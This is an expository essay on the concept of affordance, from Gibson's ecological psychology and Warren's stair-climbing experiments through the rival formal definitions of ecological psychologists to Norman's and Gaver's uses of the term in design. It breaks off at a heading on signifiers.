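# Vagueness and Overextension of the Concept of Affordance

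## What did Gibson mean by an affordance, and how can a concept be stretched?

An affordance is something an environment makes possible for a particular animal or person. A chair affords sitting to an adult, and a puddle affords drinking to a dog. The word began as a technical term in the psychology of perception. Designers, teachers, media scholars and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since adopted it, and many of them use it loosely. Critics say it now means any feature of a product, or any possibility at all, and some want to abandon it. Whether they are right depends partly on the word's original meaning, which was more exact than later uses suggest, and partly on what kind of fault they allege.

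### Gibson's definition

The American psychologist James J. Gibson gave the definition that later writers usually quote in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. An environment's affordances are what it offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". Gibson made up the noun from the existing verb "to afford" because he wanted one word for a fact that concerns the environment and the animal together.

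Gibson's opening example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all of these properties without mentioning an animal, but could not tell from the measurements alone whether the surface affords support, because what counts as large or rigid enough depends on the animal's body. Water supports a water bug but not a horse. A seat must be about knee-high, and a child's knee is lower than an adult's. Grasping also depends on the body. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the distance between opposite faces must be less than the hand's span.

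Because an affordance is defined relative to an animal, one can't list an object's affordances the way one lists its components. A phone has a camera no matter who picks it up, but it affords taking a photograph to an adult with a free hand and not to a newborn. The animal contributes its ability (leg length, strength, skill), which ecological psychologists, who built on Gibson's work, call its "effectivity". They still disagree about whether the affordance itself is a property of the object or a relation between object and animal.

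An affordance does not change when the animal's wishes change. Gibson got the idea of affordances from the work of the Gestalt psychologists, but he disagreed with them on this point. Kurt Koffka, one of their leading figures, held that a postbox has a "demand character", a felt pull, only for someone with a letter to send. Gibson answered that the real postbox affords mailing to "a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system", whether or not that person has a letter to send. *Affordances*, an encyclopedia entry by the cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero (2024), gives the simpler example of an apple, which affords eating to a person who is not hungry but never to a cat. The concept therefore excludes desires and feelings. It also excludes outcomes, because the apple affords eating even if no one ever eats it.

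Nor does anyone have to notice. Chemero reckons that an ordinary situation contains thousands of affordances for a person, most of which go unremarked; the chair you are sitting on affords crawling under. Perception can also go wrong, and Gibson discusses two cases in which it does. An adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. The door afforded collision all along, and the adult did not see that. In the "visual cliff" experiment, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960, a sturdy sheet of glass extended over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass and would not venture out on it, although it would have held them. If an affordance were whatever the perceiver takes to be possible, neither the adult nor the infants could have made a mistake. (The designer Donald Norman later gave the word a sense closer to that one.)

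People most easily forget that Gibson's definition covers what the environment offers an animal "for good or ill." A knife affords cutting, and held another way it affords being cut. A cliff edge affords a walk along the top and a fall over the side. Some substances afford an animal nutrition and others afford poisoning, and Gibson insists that these are biological facts, distinct from whether the eating was pleasant. On his definition, praising a product for "having affordances" makes little sense, because everything has them, including deadly things.

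### Direct perception

On the usual account of vision, animals infer what their surroundings offer. The eye receives an image that indefinitely many scenes could have produced, so the perceiver must use prior knowledge to work out which scene is the likeliest. Gibson thought this circular, because it explains knowledge of the world by assuming that the perceiver already has some. He proposed that perception is direct. The light around a moving observer has enough structure to specify what the surroundings afford, and animals pick up that structure without inferring anything. Chemero illustrates the difference with an ant and a glob of honey. On the inferential account, the ant identifies the glob as honey, remembers that honey contains sugar and that it can eat sugar, and concludes that it can eat the honey. On Gibson's account, the ant directly perceives that the glob is edible and eats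 it.

The horizon provides an example of the structure in light that Gibson had in mind. When you stand on level ground and look at a distant post, the horizon is at your eye height, so it crosses the post at that height, or would if the post were tall enough. If the top of the post reaches a third of the way from its foot to the horizon line, the post is a third as tall as your eyes are high. This holds at any distance, so you don't need to estimate how far away the post is. The light contains information about the post's height relative to your own body, which is what matters for stepping over it.

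William Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, states the general hypothesis that each property of the environment that animals can perceive has some pattern in the stimulation, however complex, that specifies it. The hypothesis does not imply that animals perceive every property of the physical world correctly, or that every property leaves such a pattern. Gibson's own examples of hidden danger, such as the shark under calm water and the electric shock in a radio cabinet, fit these limits.

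Direct perception is a thesis about how animals detect affordances, while the other parts of Gibson's account say what an affordance is. Gibson separated the two issues when he wrote that the central question was whether light carries the information, not whether affordances exist. Most cognitive scientists, according to Chemero, assume that perception results from mental computation. They can still believe in affordances. Rejecting direct perception means giving up Gibson's psychology, but it doesn't change what "affordance" means, whereas removing the animal from the definition does.

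### Warren's stairs

All of this would be worth little if nobody could check whether a given affordance claim was true. The first published experiments designed to do so, according to Chemero, are those of Warren, in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), and they concern stairs. Warren varied the height of the riser, the vertical part of a step, and asked people to judge by looking whether they could climb it. He expressed each riser as a proportion of the observer's leg length:

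π = R / L

where R is the riser height and L the leg length. The ratio has no units, so one can compare people of any size. Observers put the boundary between climbable and unclimbable at about π = 0.88, that is, at a riser 88 per cent as high as their legs were long. Warren found leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height, according to OUHSC's *Climbability*, a teaching page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center whose writer wrongly gives the task as sitting.

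A hypothetical person who is 190 cm tall and measures 96 cm sitting has 94 cm of leg, so the highest step they can climb is 0.88 × 94, or about 83 cm. Another who is 160 cm tall and measures 84 cm sitting has 76 cm of leg, so their highest step is 0.88 × 76, or about 67 cm.

| Riser height | Ratio for the tall person (leg 94 cm) | Ratio for the short person (leg 76 cm) | Who can climb it |
|---|---|---|---|
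| 60 cm | 0.64 | 0.79 | Both |
| 75 cm | 0.80 | 0.99 | Only the tall person |
| 90 cm | 0.96 | 1.18 | Neither |

Whether a 75 cm step is climbable depends on the animal, so the definition of an affordance has to mention the animal. For a given animal, climbability is a fact that we can check with a tape measure and an attempt to climb the step.

Tall and short observers put the limit of what they could climb at the same proportion of their own leg length. Had they judged steps by height in centimetres, they would have put it at the same riser height, and the claim would have failed. The judged limit also agreed with the one Warren predicted from a biomechanical model of climbing, which did not depend on anyone's judgement. He also measured the energy people spent while climbing, and the riser height that required the least energy predicted the one people preferred by eye.

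The number applies only to stepping up on two legs; a person using hands and knees can get onto a higher ledge. It is also based on leg length alone, which works for healthy young adults, but researchers who later tested older people had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model. The result shows that people accurately see steps in proportion to their bodies. It does not establish direct perception, because a theorist who thinks the brain computes that proportion from stored knowledge can accept all the data.

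The experiments supply a pattern for a testable affordance claim. Such a claim specifies a kind of user, an action, a measurable property of the environment, a measurable ability, and a value at which the action stops being possible.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and stretching

People who complain that a word has lost its meaning may be complaining about quite different things.

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or once every two weeks, so two colleagues who agree to a biweekly meeting may have different schedules in mind. A word is vague when it has one meaning with borderline cases that the definition does not settle. "Rush hour" clearly includes 8:30 on a Monday morning, but its meaning does not settle whether 9:40 counts. Conceptual stretching happens when speakers apply a word to new cases by dropping part of its definition without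 saying so. For example, some people who eat fish call themselves vegetarians. If enough people do this, a host can no longer tell whether a vegetarian guest eats fish.

A speaker can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended, and vagueness by setting a threshold or accepting borderline cases. Neither remedy fixes overextension, so the host with the salmon has to restore the missing part of the definition or use a new word for the wider group.

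"Affordance" is open to all three complaints. Chemero finds Gibson "sometimes imprecise" because he writes as if affordances were properties of objects in some places and relations in others, which is a source of ambiguity. The concept can be vague even for stairs, since it is unclear whether a step affords climbing to a person who manages it on seven attempts out of ten. The psychologists Franchak and Adolph (2014) report that formal definitions of the "critical point", where an action shifts from possible to impossible, vary greatly between studies, which makes the studies harder to compare. This problem is real but small, because researchers can agree on a success rate and go on measuring.

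Stretching does more damage, and the classic account of it comes from political science. Giovanni Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970) examined how political scientists had applied terms developed for Western political systems all over the world. Sartori started from the logical distinction between a concept's extension, the set of cases it covers, and its intension, the set of attributes a case must have to count. Removing a required attribute can add cases but never exclude any. "Vehicle" covers more things than "bicycle" because it requires fewer attributes, so it also tells you less about each thing it covers.

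Sartori accepted general concepts as long as scholars made them general by openly removing attributes, which he called moving up the ladder of abstraction. The resulting concept covers more cases but conveys less information about each one. He objected to stretching, in which a scholar applies a concept to more cases while still writing as though it had its narrow meaning.

Gibson's definition makes it fairly easy to see which part a given use of the term leaves out. An affordance becomes a feature if the animal is left out, and a benefit if "or ill" is left out. It becomes what a user believes to be possible if it depends on someone noticing it, and an outcome if what is offered is not distinguished from what is accepted. A writer may have good reasons to discuss any of these, but it is a mistake to call a feature an affordance and then draw conclusions that would follow only if someone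 had checked the feature against a user's abilities.

Applying the concept to a new subject does not in itself stretch it, however. Gibson wrote that "behavior affords behavior", counted what the buyer affords the seller among his examples, and included economic and political behaviour in the theory's scope. His postbox affords mailing only where a postal system exists. An affordance of a social network therefore need not stretch the concept any more than an affordance of a postbox does, provided that the parts of the definition still apply.

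A defender of loose usage could also quote Gibson on definitions, but I doubt that his argument extends to the word "affordance." He agreed with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that nobody can list the necessary and sufficient features of a class of things that share a name. He thought this was harmless because a person can see what a stone is good for without deciding whether it is a missile or a paperweight. But two researchers must mean the same thing by "affordance" to know whether their findings agree.

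### Why the wording matters

Gibson saw that people change their surroundings to change what those surroundings afford them. They build stairways so that a steep slope affords ascent, and in making life easier for themselves they have made it harder for most other animals. Researchers now use the word for claims of this kind about technology and society. Harwood and Hafezieh (2017) explain its appeal in *‘Affordance’*. One older way of explaining why people adopt a technology emphasizes its properties and becomes deterministic, while another emphasizes the meanings people read into it and neglects the object itself. The concept of affordance is meant to account for both the properties and the meanings.

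Harwood and Hafezieh nonetheless find everyday use of the word "fraught with vagueness". They also caution that an affordance is necessary for an action but not sufficient for it. Warren's stairs illustrate this, since the fact that a staircase is climbable does not explain why anyone went upstairs. To write that a platform "affords" polarisation is to name an outcome without specifying the user, the action or the ability, and it is hard to say what observation would count against the claim.

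## Did ecological psychologists agree on what an affordance is?

Ecological psychologists generally agree on which steps a given person can climb, because Warren's method lets anyone check. But they have never agreed on what kind of thing an affordance such as climbability is, and the disagreement goes back to Gibson's own writing. People who complain about the word "affordance" often say that Gibson gave it a precise meaning and that designers and media scholars later spoiled it, which is only partly true.

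### What Gibson left open

In his 1979 chapter, Gibson wrote that affordances are neither objective nor subjective properties, or are "both if you like". A step's height, for example, is objective, because it is 75 cm whoever measures it. Whether the step looks daunting is subjective, because that depends on someone's experience. Climbability fits neither category. Whether a woman with 94 cm legs can climb the step does not depend on what she thinks or feels, but it does depend on her body. Similarly, a size 42 shoe fits some feet and not others, whatever anyone thinks.

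Gibson's text supports more than one answer to what an affordance is. He wrote that an object offers what it does because it is what it is, which suggests that the affordance belongs to the object. He also wrote that an affordance "points both ways", to the environment and to the observer, which suggests that it belongs to neither alone. Even careful readers can slip between these two views. Harwood and Hafezieh report that for Gibson an affordance resides in neither the object nor the subject, but a few pages later they list him among the writers who locate it in the object.

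Gibson's wording also changed over time. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), roboticists who wanted a definition they could program, quote a 1977 version in *To afford or not to afford*. In it, Gibson suggested, "subject to revision", that an affordance is a specific combination of the properties of a thing's substance and surfaces, taken with reference to an animal. This definition emphasizes the thing more than the 1979 chapter does. Gibson died the year the book came out, and Şahin and colleagues agree with an earlier historian of the term that he had not finished working on the concept.

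In 1981, seven years before Norman brought the word into design, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that Gibson's theory excluded too little. If Gibson set no limit on the properties an animal can pick up directly, they argued, then calling the perception of some property "direct" explained nothing. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied in *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981) that laws relating organisms to the affordances of their environment supply this limit.

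### Four definitions and one step

Four attempts to define affordances precisely have shaped the debate since then. They are easiest to compare using one example, the 75 cm step that a tall climber can step up but a short climber cannot.

Michael Turvey, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, published one of the earliest formal definitions in 1992. For him an affordance is a disposition of the environment. A disposition is a property that shows itself only in the right circumstances. Salt is soluble even in a dry cupboard, and it dissolves when it meets water. Dispositions come in pairs, because the salt's solubility needs the water's power to dissolve it, and Turvey accordingly paired each affordance with an effectivity of the animal. He wrote the pairing like this:

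Wpq = j(Xp, Zq)

X is a thing in the environment, here the step, and p is one of its properties. Z is the animal, here the climber, and q is one of her properties. The function j stands for bringing the two together, and Wpq is the system that results, a person climbing a step. Then p is an affordance of X, and q is the matching effectivity of Z, if and only if there is a third property r that meets these conditions:

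- The system Wpq has r.
- The system Wpq has neither p nor q.
- Neither X nor Z has r by itself.

In this example, r is the climbing. The step's height and rigidity can combine with the tall climber's legs to produce climbing, but not with the short climber's. A disposition is always relative to its partner, as when salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so Turvey does not have to say that the step both has and lacks the affordance.

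Thomas Stoffregen (2003), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, objected that this puts the affordance in the wrong place. Suppose that affordances belong to the environment alone and that affordances are what animals perceive. Then an animal perceives facts about the environment and nothing about itself. The climber would still have to work out what the step allows her to do, and Gibson had wanted a theory of perception without that extra working out. Stoffregen kept most of Turvey's symbols and changed what they define:

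Wpq = (Xp, Zq)

Stoffregen starts from the relation between a property of the environment, p, and a property of the animal, q, which he writes p/q. This relation defines a higher-order property, which is an affordance if and only if the animal and environment have it together and neither has it alone. Warren's ratio of riser height to leg length is one such relation, though Şahin and colleagues call a simple division "a crude simplification" of what relates an animal to its surroundings. On Stoffregen's definition, the tall climber and the step together have climbability, the short climber and the step together lack it, and the step by itself has only a height.

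The two formulas look nearly the same, but Turvey uses "affordance" for p, a property of the step, while Stoffregen uses it for h, a possibility that belongs to the step and the climber jointly.

Stoffregen's objection is weaker than it first appears, because he grants that the observer's position and the environment are specified together. For example, the horizon crosses any distant post at the viewer's eye height, so the light already relates the post's height to her body, and she may not have to relate the two in a separate step. A follower of Turvey can therefore hold that affordances are properties of the environment and still say that a climber perceives them directly.

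Chemero published his own account in 2003, in the same special issue of the journal *Ecological Psychology*, which grew out of a debate at the 2002 North American meeting of the International Society for Ecological Psychology. He agreed with Stoffregen that the affordance is not in the environment alone, but he called it a relation and not a property of a system:

Affords-φ (feature, ability)

Here φ is a behaviour, the feature belongs to the environment and the ability belongs to the animal. The relation Affords-climbing holds between the step's height and the tall climber's ability to step up, but not between that height and the short climber's ability.

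Chemero's formula includes the action and Stoffregen's does not, so with Chemero's one can ask separately whether the step affords the short climber climbing and whether it affords her sitting. Chemero also replaced body measurements with abilities, meaning what an animal can do because of its evolution and its own history. If the tall climber has just had a knee operation, the step is still the same height relative to her legs, but she has lost the ability to climb it, so the relation no longer holds.

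The philosopher Andrea Scarantino returned to dispositions in *Affordances Explained* (2003) and separated the background conditions a disposition needs from the condition that triggers it. For the step, the background conditions would include a dry surface, enough light and a climber in normal health. The trigger is the climber's choice to climb. If the background conditions hold and the tall climber makes that choice, she climbs, or at least has some definite chance of climbing. Scarantino allows affordances that are only probable, so his account covers a person who manages a step seven times in ten. Some affordances need no choice. A cliff edge affords falling, for example, and the trigger can be a loose stone.

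### The empty staircase and the climber who stays put

The same people can climb the step on all four accounts, but the accounts differ on two odd cases: a step in an empty building, and a tall climber who stands at the bottom and does nothing.

| Account | What the affordance is | Step in an empty building | Tall climber who does not climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turvey | A disposition of the step, paired with an effectivity of the climber | Still climbable, as dry salt is soluble | Needs explaining, because paired dispositions show themselves when they meet |
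| Stoffregen | A property of step and climber together | No affordance, because there is no system | The affordance exists without the intention to use it |
| Chemero | A relation between the step's height and a climbing ability | Still climbable for people elsewhere who have the ability | The relation holds whether or not she uses it |
| Scarantino | A disposition of the step, with a background and a trigger | Still climbable for a specified climber | The trigger has not occurred |

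The empty building becomes a harder case if we also remove every climber in the world. Turvey's dispositions come in pairs, so critics conclude that a ledge on a lifeless planet has a height but no affordances. Chemero's relation would also be missing one of its terms, the animal. This is a problem for anyone who, like the ecological psychologist Edward Reed, wants affordances to explain evolution. Reed saw affordances as resources that exert selection pressure on animals, and a resource has to exist before the animals that evolve to use it. A defender of Turvey or Chemero can answer that heights, slopes and sugars exerted the pressure, and became affordances as animals able to use them appeared. This answer seems adequate, although it gives up the idea that affordances themselves exert selection pressure.

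Stoffregen objected to Turvey's view that affordances are dispositions: "Disposition and suitable circumstance equals actuality." Salt, for example, dissolves whenever it is put in fresh water. If a step's climbability were a disposition of that kind, a person with the right legs would climb the step whenever she came to it, and often she doesn't. Stoffregen adds that the number of actions open to an animal at any moment is unlimited. The same person could also sit on the step, kick it or lean a bicycle against it, but she cannot do all of these at once. In his own account, an action follows only when an affordance meets a matching intention.

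Chemero also argued that a disposition never fails in the right circumstances, whereas a person who can walk sometimes trips. He concluded that abilities are not dispositions, so an affordance cannot be one of a matched pair of dispositions.

Scarantino's trigger seems to answer Stoffregen. The climber's choice is one of the triggering circumstances, so they are incomplete until she chooses to climb, and the step can be climbable all day without anyone climbing it. His probable affordances also partly answer Chemero. However, the analysis of the step's affordance now includes a person's choice. Gibson held that affordances do not depend on what the animal wants, and Scarantino can agree, since what the climber wants determines only whether the affordance is manifested.

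Şahin and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement came from writers describing the same scene from different viewpoints. They imagine a robot dog playing with a ball while a hidden person watches. From the dog's viewpoint, the dog has the ability to push the ball. From the ball's viewpoint, the ball offers pushing to dogs and throwing to humans. The watcher sees a possibility in the dog and the ball together. Şahin and colleagues argue that writers, including Gibson, moved between these viewpoints without saying so. This explains some of Gibson's apparent contradictions well, but the definitions still disagree about whether the ball affords pushing when no dog is present.

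Nobody has since produced a definition the whole field accepts. Withagen and colleagues concluded in 2012 that "a full-blown account of affordance still awaits us", as quoted in Basden's *Philosophical Issues in Affordance*, a review for information systems researchers.

### Skills and social practices

The next change came from within the ecological approach and widened the range of things that count as affordances. Ecological psychologists had mostly studied stairs, doorways, gaps and graspable objects, on the assumption that affordances mainly concern moving about and handling things. The philosophers Rietveld and Kiverstein (2014) rejected this assumption in *A Rich Landscape of Affordances*. They argued that the affordances an environment offers depend on the animal's skills, so humans, who have a great many skills, live among a great many affordances.

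Rietveld, in *Situating the Embodied Mind in the Landscape of Affordances*, restates the definition of affordances as relations between an aspect of the environment and the abilities available in a "form of life". This is Wittgenstein's term, and here it means the settled ways a group of people or animals lives and acts. Some human abilities are bodily, and others depend on training and custom. Writers who use this framework say that a sad friend affords comforting, that a surgical room affords a surgeon an operation, and that a white page affords a correct description as white. van Dijk and Rietveld (2017), in *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances*, go further and treat the social and the material as intertwined, so that a cup is never first a physical object to which people later add customs.

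The best evidence that this is still Gibson's concept is his postbox, which affords mailing only where there is a postal system. Getting a letter to another city takes collectors, sorting offices and an agreement about stamps. If the postal service closed, the box would afford only dropping paper into a container. Gibson had thus already let an affordance depend on a social practice. In *Explaining multistability*, a paper on why people can use one technology in many ways but not in every way, de Boer (2021) finds further support in Gibson's idea of a niche. A niche, Gibson wrote, "refers more to how an animal lives than to where it lives", and humans live largely by shared practices.

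If two identical postboxes stand on the same street but the postal service has stopped emptying one of them, only the other affords mailing. The same light reaches a passer-by from each box, so that light can't specify which one affords mailing. By contrast, a step's height and the viewer's eye height together shape the light that reaches her.

Gibson's own remarks on the postbox already contain this difficulty. He says that people perceive what the postbox affords when they identify it as a postbox, and that they apprehend this whether the box is in sight or out of sight, although a box around the corner sends no light to the eye. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he says that a person need not classify and label things to perceive what they afford. It is hard to see how both remarks can describe one kind of perception. The problem matters more for Rietveld and Kiverstein, since cases like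 the postbox are central to their account and marginal to Gibson's.

Their defenders can reasonably reply that postal services paint their boxes alike and normally remove or seal disused ones, so in a working community the look of a postbox is a reliable guide to what it affords. A person can learn to respond to that regularity without reasoning about sorting offices each time. But the regularity lasts only as long as people maintain it. Gibson's opponents can accept all this and still say that the passer-by has learned a sign and draws a very quick inference from it. The reply explains how such perception can be fluent and skilled, but it doesn't show that the perception is direct in Gibson's sense.

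How much this matters depends on what the concept is for. *A Remedy called Affordance* ties it closely to direct perception, attributing two claims to Gibson: that perception relates an animal to its environment with nothing in between, and that what animals perceive are possibilities for action. For example, someone about to cross a gap perceives that it is shorter than her step, not its length in centimetres. On the usual view, the two claims imply each other, and the concept serves no special purpose outside Gibson's theory. Scarantino, by contrast, meant his analysis to stand without the more controversial claims of Gibson's school.

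Some ecological psychologists want to reserve the word for possibilities that animals can perceive, and would not apply it to much of the landscape that Rietveld and Kiverstein describe. That is too strict by Gibson's own standard, because he allowed for affordances that nothing in the light reveals, such as the danger of a shark under calm water. The working postbox's affordance for mailing letters is just as real. The sounder conclusion is that the wider concept keeps Gibson's definition but, for many of the cases it adds, gives up his explanation of how animals detect affordances.

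A second problem with Rietveld and Kiverstein's definition is that it can obscure differences between individuals. Chemero's relation held between a feature and the abilities of particular animals, whereas Rietveld and Kiverstein refer to the abilities available in a form of life. The human form of life includes people who can step up 75 cm, so the step belongs to the human landscape of affordances even though the short climber cannot use it. Rietveld and his colleagues have a separate expression, the "field of relevant affordances", for the possibilities that matter to one individual in a given situation, but a reader who knows only the landscape may miss this distinction. De Boer quotes Gibson's remark that affordances are "unique for that animal". Under the landscape definition, a building inspector could correctly record that a staircase affords access to humans, even if a visitor in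 a wheelchair could not use it.

### Inherited confusions and new ones

The concept was therefore still unsettled when Norman took up the word in 1988. Gibson had left it unclear whether an affordance belongs to a thing or to a thing and an animal together. A media scholar who attributes an affordance first to an app, and then to the app and its user, repeats this ambiguity. Gibson also extended the concept to social life. He said that a postbox affords posting a letter where there is a postal system, and someone could cite this to argue that a messaging service affords organising a protest if there are people at the other end. He also left it unclear where direct perception stops.

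The formal disputes came after Norman's book, in 1992 and 2003, so they cannot have misled him. They do show what ecological psychologists were unwilling to give up. All four definitions include the animal, whether as the property q, as an ability or as the climber whose choice is the trigger, so one could not list a product's affordances without saying whose they are. None of the definitions makes an affordance depend on the user's believing in it, or treats a result of the action, such as arriving late or getting fit, as the affordance. The disagreement between Turvey and Stoffregen therefore cannot explain why a writer uses the word for a feature, a belief or an outcome, because either man's definition would have ruled out that use.

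A newer confusion arose among philosophers who knew Gibson's work well. De Boer glosses affordances as "potentialities or solicitations for actions", and describes an environment that solicits some actions and not others. But an action can be possible for a person without soliciting them, a distinction Gibson had used the postbox to make against Koffka. Other ecological psychologists preserve it by calling the actions that attract a person at a given moment "invitations". Without this distinction, a claim that a technology affords an action can turn into a claim that it encourages the action, which requires separate evidence.

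## What did Norman change, and why did he later propose signifiers?

Donald Norman, an engineer turned cognitive psychologist, brought the word "affordance" into design to address a practical problem, not to settle its definition. During a sabbatical in Cambridge, England, he had struggled with British taps, light switches and doors. In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), later renamed *The Design of Everyday Things*, he asked how people cope with tens of thousands of objects, many of which they encounter only once. Norman (1999) recalled his answer in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*: an object's appearance can supply the information people need to work it.

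Gibson had provided part of that answer. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the opening chapter of the revised book, Norman (2013) recalls that the two argued for years. Norman thought the brain had to interpret what the senses delivered, so he never accepted Gibson's theory of direct perception. But he admired Gibson for noticing how much information the world contains about what people can do in it, and he adopted the term "affordance".

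### The 1988 definition

McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances: Clarifying and Evolving a Concept*, quote Norman's 1988 book, which defines "affordance" as "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", chiefly those that determine how someone could use it. A chair affords, or "is for", support, and therefore affords sitting. Norman added that affordances give strong clues to how things work, so when a designer uses them well, people know what to do just by looking.

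This definition leaves out the animal. For Gibson, a chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a newborn. The words "is for" also bring in purpose, which Gibson had kept out. A chair can afford injury to someone who walks into it in the dark, but it is not for injuring people.

Norman's larger change was to make what an object affords depend partly on how people perceive it. In an endnote he wrote that affordances "result from the mental interpretation of things", which draws on past knowledge and experience. On that view, it is hard to say what the adult who walked into the glass door was wrong about.

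Writers quote Norman's main definition differently. McGrenere and Ho give it as "perceived and actual", but Kaptelinin and Nardi's *Affordances in HCI* (2012) has "perceived or actual". The "or" version clearly includes properties that exist only in the user's mind, while a reader of the "and" version could suppose that a property must be both perceived and actual.

Norman knew that his view conflicted with that of Gibson's followers, but in the same endnote he calls the conflict of little relevance to the book, which was reasonable for a book about everyday objects. Trouble came later because designers had learned to use "affordance" both for what an object lets people do and for how its appearance indicates those actions.

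### Gaver's table

Within three years of Norman's book, William Gaver, a researcher at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, distinguished affordances from the perceptual information about them. In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) asked whether a person can perform an action and, separately, whether any perceptual information suggests that they can. Combining the two yes-or-no answers gives four cases.

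| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Information suggests it** | Perceptible affordance | False affordance |
| **No information suggests it** | Hidden affordance | Correct rejection |

A vertical handle on an unlocked door is a perceptible affordance for pulling the door open. If the door is locked, the handle looks the same, but the affordance is false. A pit covered with brush affords falling, but the affordance is hidden. Not trying to walk through a plain brick wall is a correct rejection.

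Norman's perceived affordances fill the whole top row, because a visitor who sees the handle thinks the door can be opened, whether or not it is locked. A perceived affordance may therefore not be an affordance in Gibson's sense, whereas Gaver's perceptible affordances always are.

McGrenere and Ho object to the name "false affordance". When the door is locked, they argue, the affordance doesn't exist, so only the information about it can be false. Gibson already had a word for this, "misinformation". The name matters because "false affordance" sounds like a kind of affordance, and anyone who includes false ones when counting a product's affordances is back to counting users' beliefs.

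Gaver did not always keep to his own distinction. He describes on-screen buttons that people could press, move and edit. Non-technical users easily pressed them with the mouse but did not spontaneously try to change them. By Gaver's table, moving and editing were hidden affordances of these buttons, yet he writes in a caption that the buttons "afford pushing, but not moving or editing". McGrenere and Ho found a similar lapse in his summary of the concept, where he requires that information about the action be available and that the action matter to a culture and a perceiver. Neither requirement is consistent with his table, which includes hidden affordances.

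Gaver also noticed that acting on an object can make a hidden affordance perceptible. A lever handle looks graspable, but its appearance may not show that it turns. A person who grasps it and presses down slightly can feel that it does, and the turned handle is then easy to pull. He called these sequential affordances. They are common on screens, where clicking one item brings up a menu of others.

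### "I put an affordance there"

By the late 1990s, screen designers were using "affordance" for things they drew. Norman was reading an email discussion list on the subject when yet another such remark, "I put an affordance there", provoked him to write the reply that became his 1999 article.

Norman argued that a computer with a screen and a mouse already affords pointing and clicking at every pixel. Drawing a circle on the screen does not change where a user can click, so it does not add an affordance. He also described ways a programmer could add or remove affordances, such as locking the mouse button whenever the cursor is in the wrong place, letting the cursor land only on spots that respond, or writing a form that accepts characters only in certain fields.

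Norman said that most of what designers draw relies on convention. Dragging the box in a scroll bar downwards makes the text move up, but *Affordances and Design*, an undated companion essay, describes early systems in which the text moved down. The hardware doesn't determine the direction. People can learn a convention and can also ignore it, whereas nobody can ignore a locked button. Whether users share a convention is therefore a question of fact, and Norman told designers to stop arguing about it and watch some people. He thought three to five would be enough for most purposes.

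Norman took much of the blame for the confusion over the term. He wrote that his book had been about perceived affordances, and that when he revised it he would replace every "affordance" with that phrase. In the revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2002) wrote that the book had introduced "perceived affordances" to designers, but the 1988 definition does not fully support that account.

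The 1999 article doesn't settle on one term for the circle on the screen, either, and describes such displays in two incompatible ways. In one paragraph Norman writes that they advertise the affordances and "are the perceived affordances". Later he writes that a picture suggesting to the user that some action is possible is "neither real nor perceived" affordance, but symbolic communication.

McGrenere and Ho thought Norman was also wrong to treat the affordances of software as physical ones, such as clicking and typing. They argued that the functions a user can invoke are affordances too. A word processor affords editing a document, just as a piano affords playing music, and pressing a key is nested within that larger affordance. I think their argument is stronger. Norman is right that a user can click anywhere on the screen, but people click to get something done. A programmer who connects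 a patch of the screen to the print command has made it possible to print from there.

### What McGrenere and Ho found

McGrenere and Ho searched two databases for "affordance" to find out how researchers in human-computer interaction were using the word. They reviewed nineteen papers, most of them from CHI, the field's main annual conference. Eight used the word to mean an action possibility, as Gibson did, and six used it to mean a perceived suggestion, as Norman originally did. The other five fitted neither sense.

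Their examples show how much these uses differed. In a paper they group with Gibson's usage, Zhai and colleagues argued for input devices of a shape and size that fingers can manipulate. In one they group with Norman's, Johnson added a bright border to a touch display, hoping it would suggest "touch here". Mohageg and colleagues used "affordance" for a feature, a virtual joystick on the screen. Vaughan wrote of a butterfly's movement affording chasing, and of an "affordance of emotion".

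Eleven of the nineteen papers departed from Gibson. The sample is small and comes mainly from one conference, and McGrenere and Ho describe their own sorting as loose, so the proportions could easily differ in a larger study. They also report that most authors who cite Gibson go on to use Norman's meaning, so a citation to Gibson is not a reliable sign of which meaning a paper uses.

They illustrate the difference between the two senses with a door that has no handle or plate and opens when pushed. On Gibson's definition, it affords opening to anyone strong enough to push it, even though nothing about it shows how it opens. As they read Norman's original use, the door has no affordance until it has a handle that signals which way it opens and the person has learned to read such handles.

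McGrenere and Ho conclude that Norman treated two design tasks as one. Designers decide what a product will let people do, which determines whether it is useful, and how people will find that out, which helps determine whether it is usable. A word processor with clear menus but no way to make footnotes, for example, would be usable but not very useful to a historian. If an editor then reported that the program "lacks affordances", the programmer couldn't tell whether to write a footnote function or draw a better icon for one.

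McGrenere and Ho wanted to extend Gibson's definition as well as restore it. Gibson wrote as if an affordance either exists or doesn't, which they thought too crude for design because it groups a stair that someone can barely climb with one she can climb easily. They proposed that designers score each affordance on two scales, how easy the action is and how clear the information about it is. In his work on stairs, Warren had already identified two points on the first scale, the easiest riser height and the highest climbable one.

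Their command-line example shows that the scales can vary independently. A user who often types "lpr -Pmyprinter" can define "lpm" to mean the same thing. Printing was already possible, but the command now takes three characters instead of fifteen. A colleague using the same machine doesn't benefit, because nothing on the screen shows that "lpm" exists. The degree of an affordance, like the affordance itself, thus depends on the user.

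It isn't clear that this requires changing Gibson's concept. One can say that a step is climbable for someone and also say how much effort it takes her, as Warren did. The scales are still useful, as long as readers don't take "easy" to mean "tempting".

### Why Norman turned to signifiers

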